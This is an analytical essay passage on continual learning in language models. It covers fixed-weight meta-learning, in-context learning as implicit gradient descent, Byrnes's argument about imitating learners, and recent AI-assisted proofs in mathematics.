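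Researchers had already published something close to a scaling law for reinforcement learning when Patel objected that none was publicly known. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights on mathematics and found that performance followed a regular curve and that larger models learned more efficiently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time and found that the early part of a stable training run predicts the rest.

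The second study also found that each curve flattens out, and that different training recipes level off at different heights. Larger models reach higher, but a developer with a poor recipe can't get past its ceiling just by running it for longer. This counts against the claim that techniques hardly matter. Amodei's fifth factor, an objective that scales, also takes a good deal of invention to find. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two promising ideas that didn't work for the company: rewarding each intermediate step, and searching systematically through partial solutions as Go programs do. Rewarding correct final answers did work, and *o1 a technical primer* describes o1's approach as the simplest possible way to add search to a language model. It was far from obvious beforehand that the simple approach would work best.

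The hypothesis also does not identify the objective for learning on the job. A program can check answers in mathematics, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, which Patel wanted help with. Amodei suspects that AI may do very well without continual learning. He is a little unsure about tasks that nobody can verify, but reports that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others.

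In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that human-level AI needs a new paradigm and asks how big a change that would be. The essay arranges past discoveries as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and longer reasoning in 2024. Small branches are frequent, so if continual learning needs only a change as large as the last two, that need is little reason to think continual learning is far away.

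For larger changes, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more. The essay's figures match a simple formula, in which the chance that the next such discovery comes within t years is

t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For a discovery as important as deep learning, it gives an even chance within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five. Alexander adds that companies could apply a new idea at full scale almost at once, because the computing power already exists. They have little reason to look for one while the old methods still produce gains, but when the gains stop, they will try the proposals they already have.

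Such changes arrive when somebody thinks of them, and no curve predicts when that will be. Chain-of-thought prompts worked on existing models, but nobody could have told from those models' scores that a change of prompt would double them. o1 came another two years and eight months later. Brown and colleagues had written in 2020 that scaling up pure prediction was likely to hit limits, and had suggested reinforcement learning as one way forward. They were right about the direction but couldn't have known it would take four years.

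Lindy's law doesn't fill this gap, because its estimate depends on when we start counting. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s. Counting from then gives even odds of a solution within nearly forty years, while counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives even odds within two. Alexander's argument shows that needing a new idea is a bad reason to be confident that continual learning is distant, but it doesn't give a good reason to be confident that it is close.

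The list of cases is also biased, because it includes only barriers that fell, which partly explains its perfect record. A reader replying to Alexander at Astral Codex Ten suggested that continual learning might remain unsolved, whatever its difficulty, because it makes little commercial sense to let a leading model keep learning when its maker will replace it within months. If that is right, companies have not yet worked as hard on continual learning as they did on reasoning, and the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that it is a different kind of problem.

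## How a network with fixed weights can still learn

The simplest version of premise 4 is that a system with frozen weights doesn't learn. The bus program is a counterexample, but a person wrote its averaging rule. A theorem from 1990 shows that a neural network can also learn with fixed weights. This rules out the defense that a network has no such rule and must stop learning when its weights stop changing, because training put everything it knows into them.

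### Turning a weight into a signal

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that normally work by changing weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so numbers can circulate in it for as long as it runs. The theorem covered most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. Cotter and Conwell demonstrated it by converting a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating weight changes, into one with fixed weights.

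Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion for a single connection. Normally the connection multiplies its input x by a weight w, and a separate program replaces w after each example, using the output y and the error δ:

new w = f(x, y, δ, old w)

The rule f is a function, so a large enough network can approximate it. An engineer can therefore build a second network that computes f and keeps the current value of w circulating in a loop. This makes w an activation instead of a weight, so the original connection now has to multiply two signals, x and w, which a small additional network can do. The enlarged network's own weights encode the learning rule and stay fixed.

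Designing such a network by hand would be laborious, but Younger and colleagues pointed out that training can find the weights, since even a recurrent network with random weights is already "a very inefficient" learner. In this approach, called meta-learning or learning to learn, a slow process adjusts the weights over many tasks, while a fast process in the activations adapts to each task.

Their simplest test used the sixteen functions that take two true-or-false inputs and give one true-or-false output, such as AND and OR. The training data contained 100 runs of 256 examples, each run following one randomly chosen function. At every step the network received the two inputs and the correct answer to the previous example, but not the identity of the function. After training, its error jumped whenever a new function began and fell again within about ten steps. On a harder set, quadratic functions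 with six coefficients, the trained network needed 30 to 35 examples to adapt to a new function. The only network design they tried that succeeded fully was the long short-term memory (LSTM), which has gates that control what enters and leaves its memory.

Younger and colleagues then looked inside the memory cells. The network for true-or-false functions had given each of the sixteen functions a code of four on-off values, so it was identifying which familiar function it had been given. That method can't work for quadratic functions, because there are infinitely many of them, and the network for those stored continuous values. Training had also given that network a signal that shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of examples so far. The bus program divides by n + 1 for a similar reason, to let early trips move the average more than later ones, but a person wrote that division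 into the program.

### Learning from rewards

These networks received the right answer after every example. People at work more often find out only whether things went well. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, applied the same approach to this kind of feedback. The network played two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out for 100 turns, and received its last choice and the resulting reward as input. It trained on 20,000 such games, with new odds each time. The researchers then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new games.

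The frozen network lost less reward to bad choices than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would do worse. More tellingly, performance fell to chance when Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs but kept the rest. The network therefore needed the rewards in its activations to find the better machine.

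Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, tried something closer to an everyday task. Their agent saw images from inside a maze and had to find a target. It trained on 1,000 arrangements of walls and targets, with two attempts at each. The activations carried over from the first attempt to the second, and the program cleared them when the maze changed. Duan and colleagues then tested the agent on 1,000 new arrangements, and also on larger mazes and with up to five attempts. The table gives the average number of steps in successful attempts.

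| Attempt | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

On the second attempt the agent was about a quarter faster in small mazes, and in 91.7% of them its path was at least as short as on the first. It had learned where the target was while its weights stayed the same. But from the third attempt on, it got slightly worse. It had never had a third attempt in training, so it had not learned to make use of one. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and explored again. By the definition in section one, which requires improvement to continue throughout use, this agent learns but is not a continual learner.

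Another of their results bears on premise 5, that no amount of pretraining supplies continual learning. With 50 slot machines and 500 turns, the agent collected 438.9 in rewards on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index and 249.6 for random play. To find out why the agent fell short, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index did. The network's activations could evidently hold enough information, but the original training had not made full use of them. In this case, better training improved how well a network learned after its weights were frozen.

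This also complicates the comparison with people. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) recreated a psychology experiment from the 1940s. In the original, monkeys chose six times between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always earned food, and then the experimenter brought two new objects. After enough pairs, the monkeys needed only one guess to learn which object had the food. A network with frozen weights learned new pairs of images in much the same way, including images it had never seen. The researchers propose that the prefrontal cortex works like this too. In their theory, the brain chemical dopamine slowly trains the connections, and the resulting circuit then learns quickly through its activity.

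If they are right, people do some of their learning without changing their own "weights", at least at first. Simulations of six experiments resembled earlier findings from neuroscience, which supports the theory but doesn't prove it. This evidence only concerns lessons that take a few trials, so it gives no reason to think anyone learns the saxophone without lasting changes to the connections in their brain.

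The 1990 theorem guarantees only that some fixed-weight network can do the learning, and a particular network may fail. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) studied small networks whose connections change during use. When the researchers switched those changes off, the network learned neither its training tasks nor an easier new one. They had expected this because the network was small and faced many tasks.

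In the notation of section two, the slow training in these experiments set θ, and thereby the rule g for updating the state. After that, θ stayed fixed, and performance on each new task improved because s(t) accumulated evidence about that task.

### A training step inside attention

Today's language models are transformers, which use attention to look up stored keys and values from earlier text rather than circulating activations in a loop as these networks do. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found that attention can have the same effect as a step of ordinary training.

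Suppose the context contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict what goes with 3. Consider ordinary training first. The model is y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. Half the summed squared error is

L(w) = ½[(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

Its slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10, which equals −10 at the start. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural network training, moves the weight against the slope. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is

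w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2

and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

Now consider attention. For the token it is working on, the layer computes a query, and for each earlier token a key and a value. It compares the query with every key and adds up the values according to how well they match. In a simplified form called linear attention, the match is just the product of key and query. Suppose the layer's weights make each example's key equal to its first number and its value equal to its second, pass the 3 through as the query, and multiply the result by 0.2. The layer then computes

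0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

No weight has changed. Gradient descent and attention give the same result because they do the same calculation in a different order. Gradient descent first computes 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2 and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies each term by 3 before adding.

Starting from w = 0 keeps the example simple. For any other starting weight, the values have to contain the starting model's errors on the examples, and von Oswald and colleagues give weights that arrange this. The step size of 0.2 also happens to equal exactly 1/(1² + 2²), so a single step reaches the right answer. Given the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, the same layer would predict 0.2 × (4×2×3 + 6×3×3) = 15.6 instead of 6. It would still take one step of gradient descent, but one far too large for these numbers.

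This shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on randomly generated linear problems, each with its own hidden rule and typically ten examples. Every problem was new, so memorising rules would not have helped. The trained layer's predictions on 10,000 test problems almost matched those of one gradient step, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the hand-built ones. On inputs outside the range used in training, the layer's predictions got worse in the same way as those of gradient descent.

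Each additional layer acts as another step of gradient descent. Trained networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent and closely matched a version that also transforms the inputs so that the steps work better. In another test, the researchers put each input and its answer in separate tokens, which is closer to how text works. A two-layer network learned to copy each answer next to its input in the first layer and take a gradient step in the second.

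This work used small networks and simple regression problems, mostly with linear attention. Standard transformers use softmax attention, which turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one. Networks with softmax attention still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning.

Other theoretical work broadens this result but also finds a problem with it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a parallel study by Akyürek and colleagues, in which transformers trained on linear problems could imitate ridge regression, a standard statistical method, as well as gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, considers the case where each token can draw only on the tokens before it, as in a language model. The construction then processes one example at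 a time with steps that never get smaller, which doesn't guarantee that the model settles on the best answer. With noisy data, steps of constant size let each new example keep pushing the estimate around. The bus program prevents this by shrinking its steps.

### Context as a change to the weights

The gradient-descent result depends on particular weights, but *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives one that holds for almost any weights. In a transformer, the output of attention goes to a small ordinary network, which first multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. Context changes the output of attention, and therefore what W multiplies. Dherin and colleagues asked what change to W would have the same effect as the context if the context were removed.

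Suppose, in one dimension, that the weight W is 2 and that for some query attention produces 1 without the context and 3 with it. With the context, the layer passes on 2 × 3 = 6. Without the context, it would pass on the same value if W were 6, because 6 × 1 = 6. For this query, reading the context is equivalent to changing the weight from 2 to 6.

In a real layer, the output of attention is a list of numbers. Write a for this list without the context and a′ for the list with it. The required change is

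ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. To check this, multiply ΔW by a. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the two cancel and leave W(a′ − a). Adding the original Wa gives Wa′, which is what the layer computes when the context is there. The only condition is that a is not zero.

The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is the smallest change that has this effect, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Such changes can matter, since researchers had already used deliberate rank-one edits to alter facts that language models state. A full transformer needs one such change per layer, plus an adjustment for the connections that carry attention's output around W. Dherin and colleagues computed all of these for a ten-layer transformer trained on linear problems. Applying them in place of the context gave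 the same outputs to about a millionth.

A language model doesn't update its weights as it reads. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the computer never calculates it. The change also depends on the query. Suppose that for a second query attention produces 2 without the context and 3 with it. The layer again passes on 6, but the weight that would replace the context is now 3, since 3 × 2 = 6, whereas the first query needed a weight of 6. No single weight works for both queries, so there is no updated model to save and use later without the context. A language model makes a new query for every token it writes, and working out the exact change for each one requires the context itself.

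The identity also does not show that the change is an improvement, because it holds even for an untrained network with random weights and for a context full of nonsense. As the context grows token by token, the changes form a sequence, which Dherin and colleagues rewrite as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is a matter of algebra, because any sequence of changes can be written that way.

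They therefore ran another experiment, giving a small pretrained transformer more and more examples of a linear problem, either in its context or by training its weights on them. The error fell similarly in both cases, and the implicit weight changes from the context pointed in much the same direction as the real ones from training. This is evidence of learning, though only on the same kind of simple problem as before.

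They also tried to make the change last. For a single-layer transformer and one fixed context, they computed the exact changes for up to 100 queries, then fitted a single permanent change to approximate all of them as closely as possible. On 100 new queries, the altered model without the context came close to matching the original model with it. This is a small example of consolidation, as described in section one, and it required a separate fitting procedure after the model had processed the context.

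### Evidence from real language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that researchers have conflated two claims. The first is that a transformer can have weights that make it carry out gradient descent on its context, and the second is that models trained on ordinary text have such weights. von Oswald and colleagues support the first, but they trained their networks on the same kind of regression problems they tested, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text.

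Shen and colleagues compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. In a model of that size, the construction would set more than 99.99% of the weights that produce keys and queries to zero, but a far smaller share of LLaMA-7B's are zero. The construction also ties one weight to the number of examples. For the step to follow the average error, the 0.2 in the calculation above would have to be 0.1 for four examples, yet people give the same frozen model four examples or forty. Shen and colleagues also followed another model, GPT-J, through part of its training. Its ability to learn in context barely changed while its weights kept changing, so the ability can't depend on one special setting of the weights.

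Shen and colleagues' most direct test was whether the order of the examples matters. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on all the examples at once. In the worked example, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) only swaps two terms in a sum, and the answer is still 6. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of classified news stories in ten different orders, its probabilities changed with the order, so it can't have been doing this kind of gradient descent. The test doesn't rule out other kinds, such as one that takes examples one at a time, whose result could depend on their order. They also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on several datasets, and the two changed the model's outputs differently. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

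*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) makes a related complaint that attempts to interpret attention as gradient descent often don't specify which error the supposed descent reduces, or on what data. More than two years later, *Beyond the Black Box* still described the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

Section three left open whether GPT-3 learned from its examples or only recognised familiar tasks, and Dherin and colleagues review the wider dispute. In a 2022 experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and performance dropped surprisingly little. A model can't be learning the rule from the labels if they don't affect its predictions. In the worked example, the labels do affect the attention layer's prediction. If the two answers are swapped, so that the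 examples become (1, 4) and (2, 2), the layer predicts 4.8 instead of 6.

But later work found that this depends on model size, and that larger models do start to follow switched labels. Other work suggests that the variety of the pretraining data matters too. Younger and colleagues' networks had already shown both kinds of behaviour. One identified which of sixteen familiar functions it was given, and the other estimated the coefficients of a quadratic that was new to it. Large language models probably do some of each. Whatever the mix, the simple form of premise 4 fails, because the trained networks in the earlier experiments learned new rules, odds and mazes with frozen weights.

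### Where the weights end

An engineer could also run the linear attention layer from the worked example by storing only a running total instead of the examples themselves. The first example adds 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 and the second adds 0.2 × 4 × 2 = 1.6, for a total of 2. When the query arrives, the program multiplies it by the total and gets 6. The total equals the w that gradient descent produced.

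An engineer can classify this number as a weight, along with the network's other multipliers, and say the model learns by changing its weights, or classify it as part of the state, along with the cached activations, and say the model has been frozen the whole time. The arithmetic and the predictions are the same either way. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed networks with such "fast weights" by 1992, and von Oswald and colleagues build on a later proof that they are equivalent to linear attention. Softmax attention keeps every key and value and can't reduce them to one total of fixed size, so its cache is easier to distinguish from its weights.

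So we can't tell whether a system learns just from knowing that its weights are frozen. Premise 4 also depends on the claim in section two that the state is lost or too weak, and nothing in this section refutes that claim. Duan and colleagues' agent lost everything it had learned about a maze when the next one began, and even its larger mazes had only 81 squares.

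## How far learning without weight changes can go

Someone defending premise 4 can accept all of this and still make a narrower claim. They can say that a network with fixed weights may learn where the target in a maze is, but that only changes to the weights would let it keep learning for years and reach an understanding its training never gave it. Slot machines and small mazes don't refute this claim, because nothing in them takes years to learn.

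Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a detailed case for it in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and in long exchanges in the comments.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes thinks that people who discuss language models define continual learning too narrowly, as not losing track of information, and so suggest longer context windows or better notes. Byrnes's examples are the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games; AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself; and a person over a lifetime. Each starts with little or no skill, becomes an expert by building on earlier learning, and works out things that nobody has demonstrated to it. Byrnes argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a teenager becomes a leading expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

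Byrnes then asks whether a frozen network could copy such a learner. In his example, a deep Q-network starts with random weights and gradually gets better at the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of updates. A transformer trains on the whole record of that play, predicting each next move much as a language model predicts each next token. Its developers then freeze it and let it continue the record on its own. It may well play as the Q-network did at some stage, but Byrnes says it would not keep improving for another 10 million moves until it played far better than anything in the record, even if its context window could hold all those moves.

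The reason is that training can find only certain algorithms. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would consider every program that could have produced the record. It would eventually settle on the deep Q-network itself, including its learning rule, and would then go on improving as the original does. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the computations that some choice of weights can perform in a forward pass, and finds the closest match in that set. Once its weights are frozen, the transformer has only its activations to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in the deep Q-network. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

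Byrnes accepts that this leaves room for some learning. He cites von Oswald and colleagues' work on gradient steps inside attention, and allows that future language models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, since people don't form many new concepts in that time either. A model can imitate a person who has never studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, or one who has studied it for a month. But Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the month of study in a way that would extend to years spent building a field missing from the training data.

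He asks readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence. A system that trained its weights on its own output would count as a real learning algorithm by the post's standards, even if it didn't work well.

The title mentions only imitation, but leading language models also go through reinforcement learning. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes admitted mixing several claims together and stated a broader one, that no earlier training of any kind can teach a frozen network to learn in the open-ended way. The argument for a difference in kind needs this broader claim. Byrnes supports it partly by noting how much computation it takes to search for learning algorithms. Even ambitious searches have covered a space of only about 100 bits, much less than the code of one such algorithm contains. Yet ordinary training did find learning rules for the networks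 in section four, though only for simple tasks.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32. In a forward pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, including their results at earlier words. For example, layer 4 at the current word can't use what layer 7 computed at an earlier word. So however long the text is, the model can't do more than 32 layers of computation in sequence while reading it. If each layer does the work of one step of gradient descent, as in von Oswald and colleagues' networks, the model can do about 32 steps, far short of the million the Atari program needs.

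*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that every problem a transformer can solve in one forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, assuming that its numbers have limited precision. These are the problems that circuits can solve without growing deeper as the input gets longer. The circuits may use many gates side by side, including gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.

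For example, a transformer might be asked for the final order of five cups after a long list of instructions such as "swap cups 1 and 4". Following the list is easy but takes one step per swap. If TC⁰ is as limited as complexity theorists believe, no transformer can give the final order in a single forward pass for lists of every length. A transformer could still handle fairly long lists by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, since each round halves the list. Computer scientists know of no such shortcut for a million updates to a neural network, where each update depends on the errors that remain after the previous one.

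The limit changes once the model can write. If it writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each forward pass only has to apply one swap to the latest line. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps a slightly generalised transformer. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can solve the cup problem and others like it. If the number can grow as any fixed power of that length, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient program.

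This includes running the deep Q-network's learning algorithm, so a fixed number of layers doesn't rule out open-ended learning by a model that writes. But such learning could be too slow to be practical. Suppose the Atari network has a million weights and the model writes one token for each weight at every update. A million updates would take a trillion tokens, a million times the capacity of a million-token context window. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

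Byrnes accepts that a language model could in principle simulate any computer using its context window. He considers this trivial, because the model wouldn't have to understand what the simulated computer was doing. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can come to understand something deep and new in far fewer written steps than a full simulation would take.

### The linear algebra textbooks

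Byrnes argues that it can't, using another thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text from which they have removed all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, along with everything that builds on it. They put linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

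The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, depend on one another. A typical textbook sentence relates one of them to another, so a reader who knows neither can't understand it. The model has one forward pass to understand the books well enough to write a useful token. For the next token it starts again with the same weights, and the books are as hard to understand as before. So are any notes it has written, since they are about the same unfamiliar concepts.

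A person would also be lost at first. But over weeks or months of study, the "weights" in their brain would change until they understood both the sentences and their own notes. If they could send those notes back to their earlier self, the earlier self would still need to do the studying.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. It would be expensive, because the developers would have to remove much of physics, statistics and computer science as well.

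The reader who, in section two, likened the key-value cache to updated weights was answering this argument. Suppose the model works out what a matrix is and writes an explanation. The activations at the full stop can hold a rich representation of the idea, which the model can look up later without working it out again. This is a good reason to doubt that each forward pass starts entirely from scratch. But at each layer, a new token can look up only what the same layer stored for previous tokens. The fullest representation of the idea is in the late layers, so the new token can reach it only in its own late layers, when few layers remain to build on it.

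Late layers can send results back to early ones only through the tokens the model writes, which carry much less information than the layers pass forward. For each position in the text, a layer of Llama 3 8B passes 4,096 numbers to the next layer, or about 65,000 bits. A written token is one choice from a vocabulary of 128,256, or about 17 bits.

The reader thought this could still be enough if the model chose its words well. A late layer might arrive at an insight, and the model could put it in a sentence that its early layers could absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such sentences, such as the statement that a matrix can represent a linear transformation. He doesn't believe any text, whoever wrote it, could explain eigenvectors in a single forward pass to a network with no linear algebra in its weights.

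But people wrote the textbooks for other people, and a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own early layers, produce several versions of each, and detect when one isn't helping. Reinforcement learning could reward these behaviours. As training tasks get longer, a model has to learn more during each attempt to succeed, so training increasingly favours models that can. The reader conceded, though, that reinforcement learning teaches this inefficiently.

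Reinforcement learning also needs occasional successes to build on, as section three explained, so a model would have to form a new concept from its context now and then before rewards could make it do so more often. Duan and colleagues' slot-machine results are somewhat encouraging, since a different kind of training got more learning out of the same network design, although playing a slot machine doesn't require any new concepts.

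Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing but asked what would happen if the first layer could use the last layer's output for the previous token. The weights of such a network would need to contain only a rule for learning, and the activations could build up an understanding of the subject. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a state of a billion numbers could in principle imitate a billion changing weights, but he strongly doubts that anyone could train it to do so or run it at a reasonable cost.

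The modified network would still have frozen weights. If it worked, the problem with today's models would be how little of their deeper processing carries over to the next token, and a different design could fix that without changing any weights during use. The depth argument is therefore a good reason to expect current transformers to struggle with the textbooks, but a weaker reason to blame frozen weights in general.

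Many jobs may not require learning this deep. The first reader pointed out that AI research can already draw on well-developed fields, so an AI system might automate it without inventing anything comparable to linear algebra. Patel's writing assistant has an even easier task, because it must learn what one audience enjoys, and pretraining has already covered jokes, pacing and boredom at length.

### How much the context can hold

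Section two compared the size of a model's cache with the size of its weights. The same comparison for Llama 3 8B shows why storage space is a poor guide to how much a model can learn. For each token, every one of the 32 layers stores eight keys and eight values, each a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, this comes to

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or about 131 kilobytes per token. The weights take up about 16 gigabytes. The original model accepts only 8,192 tokens, so the longer texts in the table show what the same design would need if its window were larger.

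| Text in the context | Size of the cache | Most new information the tokens can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1.1 GB | 17 kB |
| 122,000 tokens | 16 GB, the same as the weights | 0.26 MB |
| 1 million tokens | 131 GB | 2.1 MB |
| 10 million tokens | 1.3 TB | 21 MB |

The last column is so much smaller because the network computes everything in the cache from the tokens and the weights. If the weights are fixed, the same text always produces the same cache (apart from rounding), so the cache can't contain more new information than the text. A million tokens of 17 bits each make 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. Ordinary text contains less new information than this because the model can predict much of it. If the model's average error is 3 bits per token, a million tokens contain less than 0.4 megabytes of new information. The rest of the cache holds intermediate results, which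 save the model from processing the text again.

In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) observe that a growing cache soon takes up more memory than the weights, and conclude that continual learning requires moving information from tokens into weights. This is a strong argument about efficiency. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that 10 million tokens is about a year of speech for someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. In this design, a cache for twenty such years would take up 26 terabytes, while the weights would stay at 16 gigabytes. The model would also have to read the cache for every new token.

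But the limit on information applies to weights as well as context, since training on the same million tokens can't extract more than 2 megabytes from them. Byrnes's examples of learning also need very little information from outside. The rules of chess fit on a page, and AlphaZero became strong by working out their consequences over millions of games, without any record of human play. A large cache has plenty of room for the results of such work. Whether a frozen model can do the work, and then build on the results, is the earlier question about depth.

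### Can the student overtake the teacher?

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried something close to Byrnes's Atari experiment. They recorded the histories of reinforcement learning agents as the agents learned, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. They called this algorithm distillation because they aimed to transfer the learning algorithm as well as the finished skill. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* reports that the transformer could then improve at tasks within its context, without any change to its weights.

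*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a critique that Byrnes relies on, offers a less exciting explanation. In Dark Room, one of the experiments, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and earns a reward for reaching a goal. Each of the 81 possible goal positions counts as a separate task. The transformer trained on some positions and then faced new ones. It could have done well with a simple rule: if an earlier episode in the context ended with a reward, go to the square where it ended, and otherwise wander about. This rule only works for finding a fixed spot in a grid. According to the critique, it would be much more telling if an agent trained on Dark Room then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

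Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer only on expert play, and it did badly when the goal moved. This comparison fits the simple rule as well as it fits the idea that the other transformer had learned how to learn from the histories. Every expert episode ended with a reward, so the transformer trained on them had no examples of what to do when the reward didn't come.

Byrnes proposes a test to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would stop recording the teacher well before it reached its best performance, train the student on this partial record, and let the student continue in the same game. A student that had absorbed only the teacher's strategies should level off near the best play in the record, while one that had absorbed the teacher's way of improving should keep getting better, as the teacher would have. Learning faster than the teacher would not distinguish them.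 Byrnes compares this to watching a friend take an hour to discover an enemy's weak point in a video game, then beating the same enemy in five minutes.

One commenter thought a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, had already met this challenge. Its training data included scrambled versions of a single task, which made it harder for the network to rely on memorised details, and a graph appeared to show the student outperforming its teacher. The commenter withdrew the claim once it became clear that the student had probably trained on much more of the teacher's progress than the graph displayed. They also cited OmniRL, a network that trained on many computer-generated tasks and could adapt to unfamiliar ones, but it did not outperform good agents that had trained on those tasks in the usual way.

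After reading three papers on algorithm distillation, Byrnes concluded that the central idea doesn't work. The exchange shows only that nobody there could point to a student that had outperformed its teacher, which is weaker evidence than a test in which the student failed to do so. Byrnes argues that researchers would have made such a success the centre of their papers, which is a reasonable but indirect argument.

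Another reader tried something similar on a very small scale, training an LSTM to imitate 50 turns of UCB, one of the standard slot-machine algorithms from section four. The LSTM kept learning successfully up to turn 100. But UCB needs only a count and an average for each machine, much like the bus program. The result shows that a frozen network can continue a simple learning process beyond the length it trained on, but it is little evidence about whether one can continue a process that has to build new concepts on top of earlier ones.

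### Old concepts and new theorems

Byrnes also supports the prediction about the textbooks with observations of language models. He thinks they are generally very good with concepts from their training data and bad at inventing and using new ones. He cited an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems then proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, which is a much harder test of his view.

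In October, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. Mathematicians understand one of the proofs fairly well. It proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

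On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independently written checking programs accepted it without errors.

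It is harder to say how original the Riemann proof's concepts are. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador assigned the steps of five computer-checked proofs to 35 fields of mathematics. By this measure, the Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. This looks like the kind of new connection Tao described. But Zador is not a mathematician, and the analysis sorted steps by the names of files and results, so it could easily miss a new concept inside a familiar field.

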